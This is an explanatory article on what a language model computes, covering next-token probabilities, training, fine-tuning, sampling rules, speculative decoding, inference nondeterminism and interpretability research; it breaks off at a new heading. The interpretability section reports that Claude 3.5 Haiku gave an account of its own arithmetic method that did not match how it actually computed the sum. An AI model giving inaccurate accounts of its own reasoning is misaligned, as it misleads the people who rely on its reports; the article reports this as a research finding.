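# Whether predicting the next token is all a language model does, and how sampling and fine-tuning change the prediction

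## What does a language model compute at each step?

A language model is a function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every item that could come next. In a large language model, the function is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights). ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar systems are built on such networks. To write a sentence, a program picks one item according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This is why people often say that these systems "only predict the next word". Some people mean this simply as a description, while others mean it as a reason to expect little of the systems.

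In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) trace word prediction to around 1950, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the psychologists George Miller and Jennifer Selfridge formalized it. Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM later coined the term "language model" for programs that counted how often words followed one another. Neural language models appeared in 2003, and the transformer, now the standard network design for large models, appeared in 2017.

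### From text to scores

Before the network processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand entries. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

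A forward pass is one run of the network, from input tokens to probabilities. It begins by looking up each token's embedding, a vector of perhaps a thousand to ten thousand numbers that belongs to that vocabulary item. In the simplest design, the network then adds a second vector that marks the token's position. At this stage the word "it" has the same embedding in every sentence, even though what it refers to depends on the context. Jurafsky and Martin use the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "it" refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired" and to the road if it continues "was too wide".

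Attention layers add information from the context to each token's vector. The network computes a query from the vector at "it" and a key from the vector at each token so far, including "it". It then rescales the dot product of the query and each key (the sum of the products of their matching entries) to get a score for how much that token matters here. The network turns the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to mix information from all those tokens into the vector at "it", which then reflects both the chicken and the road. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, and no other part of the network moves information between positions. A small feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately, and the next layer repeats both steps. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 96 such layers. Each layer adds its result to a running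 vector instead of overwriting it. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this vector represents the current token in the early layers and usually represents the next token by the last ones.

The network predicts the next token using only the final vector at the last position. It takes the dot product of this vector with a vector for each item in the vocabulary, and the result is that item's logit, a raw score that may be positive or negative. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes the network as a classifier in which everything up to the final vector builds a representation of the context, and the last step sorts contexts by next token using multi-class logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Because this last step is simple, any complex computation has to happen before it. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, a context with many possible next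 tokens takes more parameters to store and a longer vector to represent.

### From scores to probabilities

Logits can be any numbers at all, which suits a network but not a probability distribution. The softmax function repairs this. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides by the total, which makes them sum to one:

$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

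Here $z_v$ is the logit of token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the context is "the cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "floor" and "moon", with logits 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 20.09, 7.39 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 28.47, gives the next-token distribution, with probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

Only differences between logits matter. A lead of one point makes a token 2.72 times as probable as its rival, whatever the other scores are, and adding 100 to all three logits would change nothing. "Moon" keeps a small share because an exponential never reaches zero. (Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax makes the distribution more concentrated or flatter.)

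Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Its formula is

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log P(x)$$

The distribution over "mat", "floor" and "moon" has an entropy of 0.714, using natural logarithms. The entropy would be 1.099, the maximum for three tokens, if all three were equally probable, and 0 if "mat" had all the probability.

### One function, every text

A list of probabilities for one token looks like a very local thing. It defines much more than that, by an elementary rule of probability. In an illustration from Jurafsky and Martin, a model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and then gives "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" has joined the context. The probability that the text continues "all the" is the product, about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length *T*:

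$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule, and it also works in reverse. Given a probability for every whole text, we can recover the next-token distribution by division. For example, the probability that "all" follows "So long and thanks for" is the total probability of texts that begin "So long and thanks for all" divided by the total probability of texts that begin "So long and thanks for". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) states that the distribution over whole texts and the next-token distributions determine each other. "It predicts one token" and "it assigns a probability to every possible text" therefore describe the same object.

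The vocabulary needs an end-of-text token, and generation must eventually reach it with probability one. Otherwise, as Aboulalaâ explains, some of the probability goes to texts that never end. The usual families of models provably meet this condition. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, works with texts up to a maximum length, which is closer to practice because every production model has a limit on the number of tokens it can process at once.

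### What training minimises

Before training, the weights are arbitrary and so are the probabilities. Training runs the network over a very large body of text and, at each position, compares its distribution with the token that actually comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. In the running example the penalty is 0.349 if the text goes on with "mat", 1.349 if it goes on with "floor" and 3.349 if it goes on with "moon". The average over a text is the cross-entropy loss:

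$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A procedure called gradient descent then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on the next batch of text. At each position the network receives the true preceding text, even if it predicted something different. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens of text.

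How low can the loss go? Suppose that in real text "mat" and "floor" each follow this context half the time, and "moon" never does. The model's average penalty is then half of 0.349 plus half of 1.349, or 0.849. A perfect model would still pay 0.693, the entropy of the true distribution, because nobody can foresee which of two equally likely words a writer will choose. The remaining 0.156 is the model's own error, and its name is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

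$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here *P* is the true distribution and *Q* the model's. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Unlike a distance, KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping *P* and *Q* in the example makes it infinite, because *Q* gives "moon" a probability of 3.5 per cent and *P* gives it zero. Training uses the order in the formula, so the penalty is infinite when the model gives zero probability to something that does occur. The penalty for giving probability to things that never occur is much smaller. In the example, the probability given to "moon" accounts for only about 0.036 of the 0.156. Aboulalaâ connects this smaller penalty with hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements. No term in the loss measures whether a statement is true, so training directly rewards typical text, and rewards truth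 only to the extent that true statements are typical.

A table of counts from the training text would fit that text better than any network could, but it would be useless for writing because it would give probability zero to any sentence missing from the text, and almost every sentence is missing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token sequences, against some 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of training text. A network can handle unseen contexts because it maps contexts with similar continuations to nearby vectors, so what it learns from one also applies to others. Reducing the loss also requires a good deal besides grammar. A model needs some arithmetic and some literary history to predict the continuations of Jurafsky and Martin's examples "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". From another of their examples, "The professor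 said that", a model may learn to continue with "he".

By the chain rule of probability, lowering the loss on single tokens is the same as fitting the distribution over whole texts, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a related result for recurrent networks, a design older than the transformer. If training minimises next-token loss, no test with limited computing power can distinguish the model's next *k* tokens from the training text. The theorem concerns an idealised minimum, so it applies less directly to a transformer that training has brought only part of the way there.

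This stage produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training text. Developers then usually apply three more kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Preference training raises the probability of responses that people or a judge prefer and lowers the probability of those they reject. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has the model write answers, for instance to mathematics problems, and rewards those that a program confirms are correct.

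### One sentence, three claims

All of these stages change the model's weights but not the type of function it is. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, strictly defines a large language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability distribution over tokens, which is its prediction of the next one. The function does nothing until a larger system, such as a chatbot application, passes in the user's messages, runs it and draws tokens from its output. In everyday usage, people also call the whole application a language model, but under the strict definition ChatGPT is an application that contains one.

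With that definition in hand, "it only predicts the next token" can mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

The claim that a language model only predicts the next token is true by definition if it describes the bare model's output, both before and after fine-tuning. But it leaves open how the model computes that output. Shannon had people guess a hidden passage letter by letter, correcting them after each miss. They could draw on spelling, grammar or knowledge of how rooms are furnished to guess a single letter. Likewise, a function from texts to distributions can be crude or highly sophisticated, with the same softmax at the end.

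Other people mean the training objective. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper objects that next-token training is only the first step in building a product such as Claude or ChatGPT. Piper asked a base version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence with invented political history where a chatbot would have given a name. A reader replied that models at every stage of production are next-token predictors, and that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution. The two were mostly discussing different things. The reader is right about the output, and Piper is right that the objective changes, at least once preference training and reinforcement learning come in. Supervised fine-tuning still uses the next-token loss. The later methods also affect whether "predict" is the right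 word. A base model's probabilities estimate how existing text continues. After training on rewards, the probabilities still add up to one, but they no longer estimate the next token in any body of text.

The remaining claim is that the network computes its answer by something like looking up which words tend to follow which. This version would justify low expectations, but neither the model's output nor its training objective establishes it. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) imagine one model that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact cannot explain why the first is good on pitching records and poor on whisking eggs. The explanation has to include what each model has learned. They also distinguish the claim that models are just next-token predictors from the charge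 by Emily Bender and colleagues (2021) that they are "stochastic parrots", meaning that they have no knowledge of what their strings mean. The two claims are separate because real parrots mimic sounds without predicting tokens, and a next-token predictor might in principle be sensitive to meaning.

Scott Alexander (2026), in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that inferring how a model works from its training objective confuses two levels. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but it produced brains that can do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction. Next-token training may likewise produce a network whose internal steps look nothing like a comparison of word frequencies. The analogy is enough to show that the inference fails, because an objective constrains what a system achieves but leaves open how. Establishing that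 a given network contains richer mechanisms requires tracing what happens between the embedding and the logits.

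## How does repeated sampling turn the distribution into text?

A forward pass ends with a next-token distribution. The sampler, a much simpler program separate from the network, chooses a token from it. With the same weights and opening words, one sampler can produce readable prose and another endless repetition.

### The loop

In the earlier example, "the cat sat on the", the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.705, "floor" 0.259 and "moon" 0.035. The simplest sampler generates a random number between 0 and 1. It outputs "mat" if the number is below 0.705, "floor" if it is between 0.705 and 0.965, and "moon" if it is higher. If the number is 0.81, the sampler appends "floor", and the network runs on "the cat sat on the floor" to give the distribution for the next token. The loop ends when the sampler draws the end-of-text token or the text reaches the application's length limit.

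The network processes "floor" exactly as it would if a person had typed it, and the sampler never goes back to change it, so an unlucky draw affects every later distribution. Attention never uses later tokens, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions. Serving software therefore caches the results it needs from those positions and computes only the newest position.

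In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) represent the possible texts as a tree. Each branching point is a partial text, each branch is a possible next token, and each leaf is a finished text. A sampler that draws from the unmodified distribution at every step reaches each leaf with exactly the probability that the chain rule assigns to it, so it samples whole texts from the model's own distribution. Most of the sampling rules described below are designed to change that distribution.

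### Rules for choosing a token

Greedy decoding involves no chance at all. It always takes the most probable token:

$$w_t = \arg\max_v P(v \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so in the example it always picks "mat". This does not necessarily produce the most probable text. Suppose a text can begin with token A, which has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation, or with token B, which has a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. The text that begins with A has a probability of 0.4, and each of the three that begin with B has a probability of 0.2. Greedy decoding picks B and so produces a text half as probable as the one that begins with A.

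Beam search looks further. It keeps the *b* best unfinished texts, extends each by every possible token, scores the results by the sum of their log probabilities,

$$\text{score}(w_1, \dots, w_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

and again keeps the best *b*. With *b* = 2 it would keep both A and B after the first step and then find the text with a probability of 0.4. In a real tree, with tens of thousands of branches at every point, the opening of the best text may still drop out early.

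Temperature changes the shape of the distribution before a random draw. The sampler divides every logit by a number *T*:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Dividing the logits by the temperature *T* is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that the total is one. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits 3, 2 and 0 become 6, 4 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.547, 0.331 and 0.122. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. As *T* approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, and as *T* grows, the probabilities of all tokens approach equality.

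Truncation rules remove improbable tokens altogether. Each defines a set *S* of tokens to keep and divides their probabilities by the total for the set:

$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u \in S} P(u)} \text{ for } v \in S, \qquad P'(v) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The rules differ in how they define *S*. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities are. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the top and stops as soon as the running total reaches *p*:

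$$S = \text{the smallest set with } \sum_{v \in S} P(v) \ge p$$

Min-p compares each token with the leader and keeps those that have at least a fraction *m* of its probability:

$$S = \{\, v : P(v) \ge m \cdot \max_u P(u) \,\}$$

A still simpler rule, epsilon sampling, keeps every token above a fixed probability. The table shows what several settings do to the example.

| Rule | mat | floor | moon |
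|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, *p* = 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Min-p, *m* = 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, then top-p 0.9 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Top-p 0.9, then temperature 2 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0 |

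The last two rows differ only in the order of the steps. At a temperature of 2, "mat" and "floor" have a combined probability of only 0.878, so top-p also includes "moon" to reach 0.9. Min-p no longer removes "moon" either, because its probability is now 22 per cent of the most likely token's. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order, since temperature does not change their ranking.

Some applications need output in a strict format, such as JSON, which other programs can read. A mask can guarantee that the output is valid. At each step, a program that tracks the format works out which tokens could still lead to valid output, and the sampler sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so softmax divides all the probability among the remaining tokens. If a format ruled out "mat", for example, "floor" would get 0.881 and "moon" 0.119. The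 mask doesn't change the network. Even if the model put almost all its probability on invalid tokens, the output would still be valid, though perhaps not sensible.

### Why the likeliest text is a poor text

Although training raises the probability of human text, the most probable text was often close to the worst in open-ended writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) generated 5,000 passages with a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and compared several samplers with human writing. In one example, the model continued a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. A beam search for probable text, which kept 32 candidates, soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over.

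A biased coin helps show why the most probable text can differ from good writing. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but 100 actual tosses will give about 60 heads and 40 tails. Human text likewise regularly includes words that were not the most likely choice. Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probability of each successive token and found that it jumped up and down in human writing but stayed high in text from beam search. This part of the problem would remain even with a perfect model of human writing.

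The loops seem to be a separate fault in what GPT-2 had learned. Each time a phrase occurred, the model gave it a higher probability of occurring again. This held for the vast majority of phrases the researchers tried, even random ones. A sampler that favours probable text is unlikely to leave such a loop. A more thorough search with 64 or more candidates did not help either, because GPT-2 then tended to stop right after the prompt. Every added token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one. A text of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of less than one in a billion, so stopping at once can be more probable even if it is very unlikely.

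Plain sampling failed in the opposite way, with its continuation of the unicorn story drifting into nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens whose small probabilities add up. If unsuitable tokens have 2 per cent of the probability at each step, the chance that a 200-token text avoids them all is 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or under 2 per cent. Each one sampled also becomes part of the context for everything after it. Training does little to prevent this, because the loss only lightly penalises probability on tokens that never occur.

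Their remedy was top-p, which adapts to how many next words are suitable. That number varies widely, from one or two after "the United States of" to hundreds at the start of a sentence, so no single value of *k* fits both cases. Top-p keeps few tokens in the first case and many in the second. In their tests, it came closest to human text in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is on average, whereas top-k and the methods that maximise probability produced text that was too predictable. Beam search remained the usual choice for translation and summarisation, where the input largely determines the output, although very wide searches caused problems there too.

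### What truncation removes, and when it helps

GPT-2 is an old model, and research from 2026 gives a more mixed view of truncation. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news through five open models and counted how often the writer's actual next token fell outside the set a sampler would have kept. Top-k with *k* = 10 would have excluded 18 per cent of the writers' tokens, while *k* = 50 or top-p at 0.9 would have excluded about 8 per cent. The typical human choice was the model's first or second, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally choose a word the model ranks far lower. Nouns, verbs and other content words were over-represented among the excluded tokens.

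These figures sound worse than they are. In a second set of measurements, top-p at 0.9 kept about 92 per cent of the probability on average, so it should exclude about 8 per cent of human choices if the model's probabilities are right. It excluded 8.8 per cent. By this measure, people choose tail tokens about as often as the models predict, which is some evidence against the idea that the tail is mostly noise. But the match is only an average, and individual tail tokens could still have the wrong probabilities.

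A better truncation rule can exclude fewer human tokens. An epsilon rule with a floor of 0.0003 excluded 4.2 per cent of them while keeping 91 candidates on average, about as many as top-p at 0.9. The floor allows many tokens when the distribution is flat, which is where writers have most freedom, and few when it is concentrated. Garcés Arias and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to separate human from machine text using only the text's average predictability and the variety of its phrases. Across 1.8 million generated texts, the classifiers scored about 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Truncation is probably one reason they scored so high, though the collection also included beam search and other settings that make text unusually repetitive.

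For questions with a single right answer, variety matters less than accuracy. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models on grade-school mathematics and a broad multiple-choice exam at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On the exam, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points from the lowest temperature to the highest, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because more of their outputs ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. In a sample that La Rosa had Claude label, every cut-off output from Llama 3.1 8B was gibberish at 1.3 and coherent but too long at 0.7.

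For the models whose accuracy collapsed at temperature 1.3, every truncation rule raised accuracy, and the best rule for each model brought it back to within six points of its level at 0.7. For the models that held up, no rule clearly improved on plain temperature sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest gain was 3.3 points. The test used only 50 questions per task, so it cannot rule out a true gain of up to 9 points, and the largest model in the main comparison had 12 billion parameters. Even so, there seems to be little need for truncation here at ordinary temperatures. La Rosa lists default temperatures, as of July 2026, of 0.6 for one Llama model, 0.8 for the popular program llama.cpp, and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces.

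Temperature changes which tokens top-p and min-p admit, so *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a cutoff from the logits instead. The rule sorts the logits and measures the drop from each one to the next as a share of the whole range. It then divides each drop by its position in the list, so that drops near the top count for more, and cuts at the largest result. Dividing all logits by the same temperature scales every drop and the range by the same factor, so the cutoff doesn't move. The rule still gave usable answers to mathematics problems at a temperature of 10, where top-k, top-p and min-p scored close to zero, though few people have any reason to run a model at that temperature.

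Truncation also makes the tree of possible continuations small enough to search systematically. Many applications sample several answers to one question and take the majority answer, but random draws often repeat the same openings. Li and colleagues start from the greedy answer, then repeatedly find the most probable unexplored branch and complete it greedily, so that no two answers are the same. With a very small model, a vote among eight such answers was right on 44 per cent of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 41 per cent for eight random draws with the same truncation rule. Beam search improved only from 35 to 37 per cent as the number of answers rose from two to eight.

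### Sharpening tokens is not sharpening texts

A low temperature concentrates each next-token distribution on its likeliest tokens, but it does not necessarily concentrate the distribution over whole texts on the likeliest texts. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the opposite assumption a common misconception.

The texts that begin with A and B show the difference. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares the probabilities of the first tokens, which gives A 0.4² = 0.16 and B 0.6² = 0.36. After rescaling, A has a probability of 0.31. Sharpening whole texts by the same amount means squaring the probability of each text. The text that begins with A again gets 0.16, but the three that begin with B get only 0.2² = 0.04 each, or 0.12 together, so A's share after rescaling is 0.57. Sampling token by token therefore favors B here, although the likeliest text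 begins with A. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that text's probability from 0.4 to 0.31, and at a temperature of zero it never appears.

In general, let α be the power, so that α = 1/*T*, and let *c* stand for a complete continuation after token *v*. The whole-text rule gives *v* a weight of

$$P(v)^{\alpha} \sum_{c} P(c \mid v)^{\alpha}$$

with everything conditional on the text so far. Temperature uses only the first factor. The sum is 1 if a single continuation is certain, and for α above 1 it shrinks as the probability spreads over more continuations. For A it is 1, and for B it is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, which turns 0.36 into 0.12. Temperature therefore leaves out how concentrated the future is. Karan and Du argue that this matters in reasoning, where a token may look good on average and yet lead only to a large number of individually unlikely solutions.

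Nobody can compute that sum for a real model, because there are far too many continuations. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s for sampling from distributions that are hard to sample directly. The procedure starts with a text *x*, picks a random position, and has a model rewrite everything from there on to get a candidate *x′*. It accepts the candidate with probability

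$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(x')^{\alpha}\, q(x \mid x')}{P(x)^{\alpha}\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where *q* is the probability that a rewrite turns one text into the other. Otherwise it keeps *x*, and then it repeats the whole step. If the rewrites in the example always start from the first token and use the model's own probabilities, a move from one of B's texts to A's always succeeds, and a move from A's to one of B's succeeds half the time. Over many rounds the procedure spends 57 per cent of its time on A's text, as it should. Long texts need many rounds, so Karan and Du build them in blocks and run several rounds after each block. With this sampler base models came close to the accuracy of versions trained with reinforcement learning.

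Format masks have the same limitation. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.9 but only 1 per cent of the continuations sampled after it fit the required format, while token B has a probability of 0.1 and all of its continuations fit. The mask allows A because at least one valid continuation exists, so the sampler still picks A 90 per cent of the time. If one instead sampled whole texts and discarded the invalid ones, only about 8 per cent of the remaining texts would begin with A. Masking therefore guarantees the format, but the resulting texts don't follow the model's own distribution over well-formed texts.

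### Getting the same distribution faster

Speculative decoding speeds up the loop without changing its output distribution. A large model takes almost as long to process one new token as several, because much of the time is spent reading its weights from memory. A small, fast draft model therefore writes the next few tokens, and the large model computes its distributions at all those positions in a single forward pass. The sampler then accepts or rejects the drafted tokens, working from left to right.

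Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google published the acceptance rule in 2023. Let *p*(*x*) be the large model's probability for a drafted token and *q*(*x*) the draft model's. The sampler accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left\{1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right\}$$

If the algorithm rejects a drafted token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from a distribution proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*), which includes only tokens that the large model gave a higher probability than the draft model did. If it accepts the entire draft, it draws one more token from the large model's distribution for the next position.

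This is exact for any draft model. The probability that the draft model proposes a token *x* and the sampler accepts it is *q*(*x*) × min{1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)}, which is the smaller of *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*). The overall chance of a rejection is the sum of *p* − *q* over the tokens where *p* exceeds *q*, so replacements add max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) to each token's probability. The two parts add up to *p*(*x*).

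Suppose a draft model gives "mat", "floor" and "moon" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sampler always accepts "mat", accepts "floor" 86 per cent of the time and accepts "moon" 18 per cent of the time. It rejects about 21 per cent of drafts and replaces each with "mat", the only token whose probability was too low in the draft model. The final probability of "mat" is 0.5 + 0.205 = 0.705, the same as before. A poor draft model causes more rejections and so saves less time, but it does not change the distribution of the text. The rule also works if *p* is the distribution after temperature and truncation.

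### Why temperature zero can still vary

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software switches to greedy decoding. Nothing in the loop is then random, and the same prompt should always give the same text, but in practice the text can differ between runs. Anthropic told developers in an older reference page that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

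The AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained the main cause in a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, but subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chips divide up the long sums inside the network. The logits for a given prompt therefore vary slightly with how busy the server is. This usually makes no difference, but when the top two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order, and from that point on the two runs have different contexts.

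The company requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from a large open model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, which all began with the same 102 tokens. Its engineers then rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order for any batch size. This made all 1,000 completions identical, but generation was slower. In most running systems, then, other people's requests slightly affect the output. Describing a language model as a function from a text to a distribution is exact for the mathematics but very slightly wrong for these systems.

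Benchmark scores can also depend on the software that runs the model. La Rosa cites a 2026 experiment by Masoudian and colleagues, who ran three models through five inference programs and found that scores changed with the program even under greedy decoding. A small difference between two published scores may therefore come from the software rather than the models.

### Providers withdraw the settings

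For years, developers using commercial models could choose the temperature and truncation. Anthropic used to recommend a temperature near 0 for analytical questions and near 1 for creative work, but its newest models no longer let developers choose these settings freely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests, and some values cause an error. The change goes back at least to Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that on that model and on Opus 4.8, any value other than the default makes a request fail. On Amazon's cloud platform, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, and top-k is unavailable.

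*Using GPT-6*, which covers OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless they have switched off the reasoning the model does before it answers. The same rule applies to log probabilities, the option that reports the probability the model gave each token. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. With those last two models, they therefore can't use temperature or top-p to adjust the next-token distribution, or see any of its probabilities.

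Neither guide gives a reason. Watermarking may be part of the reason, at least at Anthropic. Some published watermarks steer the sampler's choices into a pattern that a detector can later recognise, which works best if the provider controls the sampler. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for 3 November state that text from several Claude models carries a watermark, and that on Claude Sonnet 4.6 it may be missing if a request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Both companies still let developers require a given output format and adjust an effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

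## What happens inside the model that the distribution does not show?

Even a complete record of a model's probabilities after every possible text would not show how the network computes them. Similarly, two programs can add whole numbers below 100 in different ways. One adds the ones, carries and adds the tens, and the other looks up the answer in a list of 10,000 sums. Both give the same answer to every sum, such as 95 for 36 + 59, so their answers can't show which method each one uses.

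A language model is too small to be a lookup table with an entry for every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000<sup>1000</sup> texts of 1,000 tokens, or about 10<sup>4699</sup>. The observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters. A real model must therefore compute its probabilities by some method that applies to many texts.

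That method could still be crude. A table that uses only the last two tokens needs at most 2.5 billion entries, and it also returns a probability for every next token. The counting argument does not rule out such a table, but models' behaviour does, because they can rhyme with a word many tokens back. Finding out what they do instead takes experiments on the network itself.

### Tracing a forward pass

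Single neurons in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, so studying them one by one explains little. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, by training a substitute for its feedforward parts. The substitute is made of 30 million "features", units that are inactive most of the time and often correspond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features raised the activity of which others, up to the logits. Because the substitute only approximates the original network, each trace is a hypothesis, which they tested by suppressing or adding features in the original and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

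One prompt was an unfinished statement about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active partway through the network and, together with features for capitals, raised the logit of "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the output became "Sacramento". The trace also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which looks more like a memorised association and contributed to the same logit.

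Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two groups of features, rather than either of the methods above. One group estimated the rough size of the sum, near 92. The other, which works like a small memorised table, used the final digits 6 and 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from text about arithmetic, separately from learning to add, so a model's account of its own method is weak evidence of how it actually got the answer.

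A newer technique gives a more direct view of what the internal vectors hold beyond the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, measures how a small change to an intermediate vector affects the final vectors at the same position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

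Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*. Multiplying a vector by this matrix and then applying the network's usual last step gives a ranked list of tokens that the vector tends to make more likely, now or later. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top token on the list was "orange" in the middle layers. In the last layers it was the rest of "crookedly", which was the token that came next, and the next-token distribution showed no sign of the fruit.

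Some of these hidden concepts affect the answer. For a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, the matching new answer ranked first after the swap in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the network works out the animal first, and that the swap doesn't work simply because the "spider" direction contains some "8".

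### A rhyme before the line

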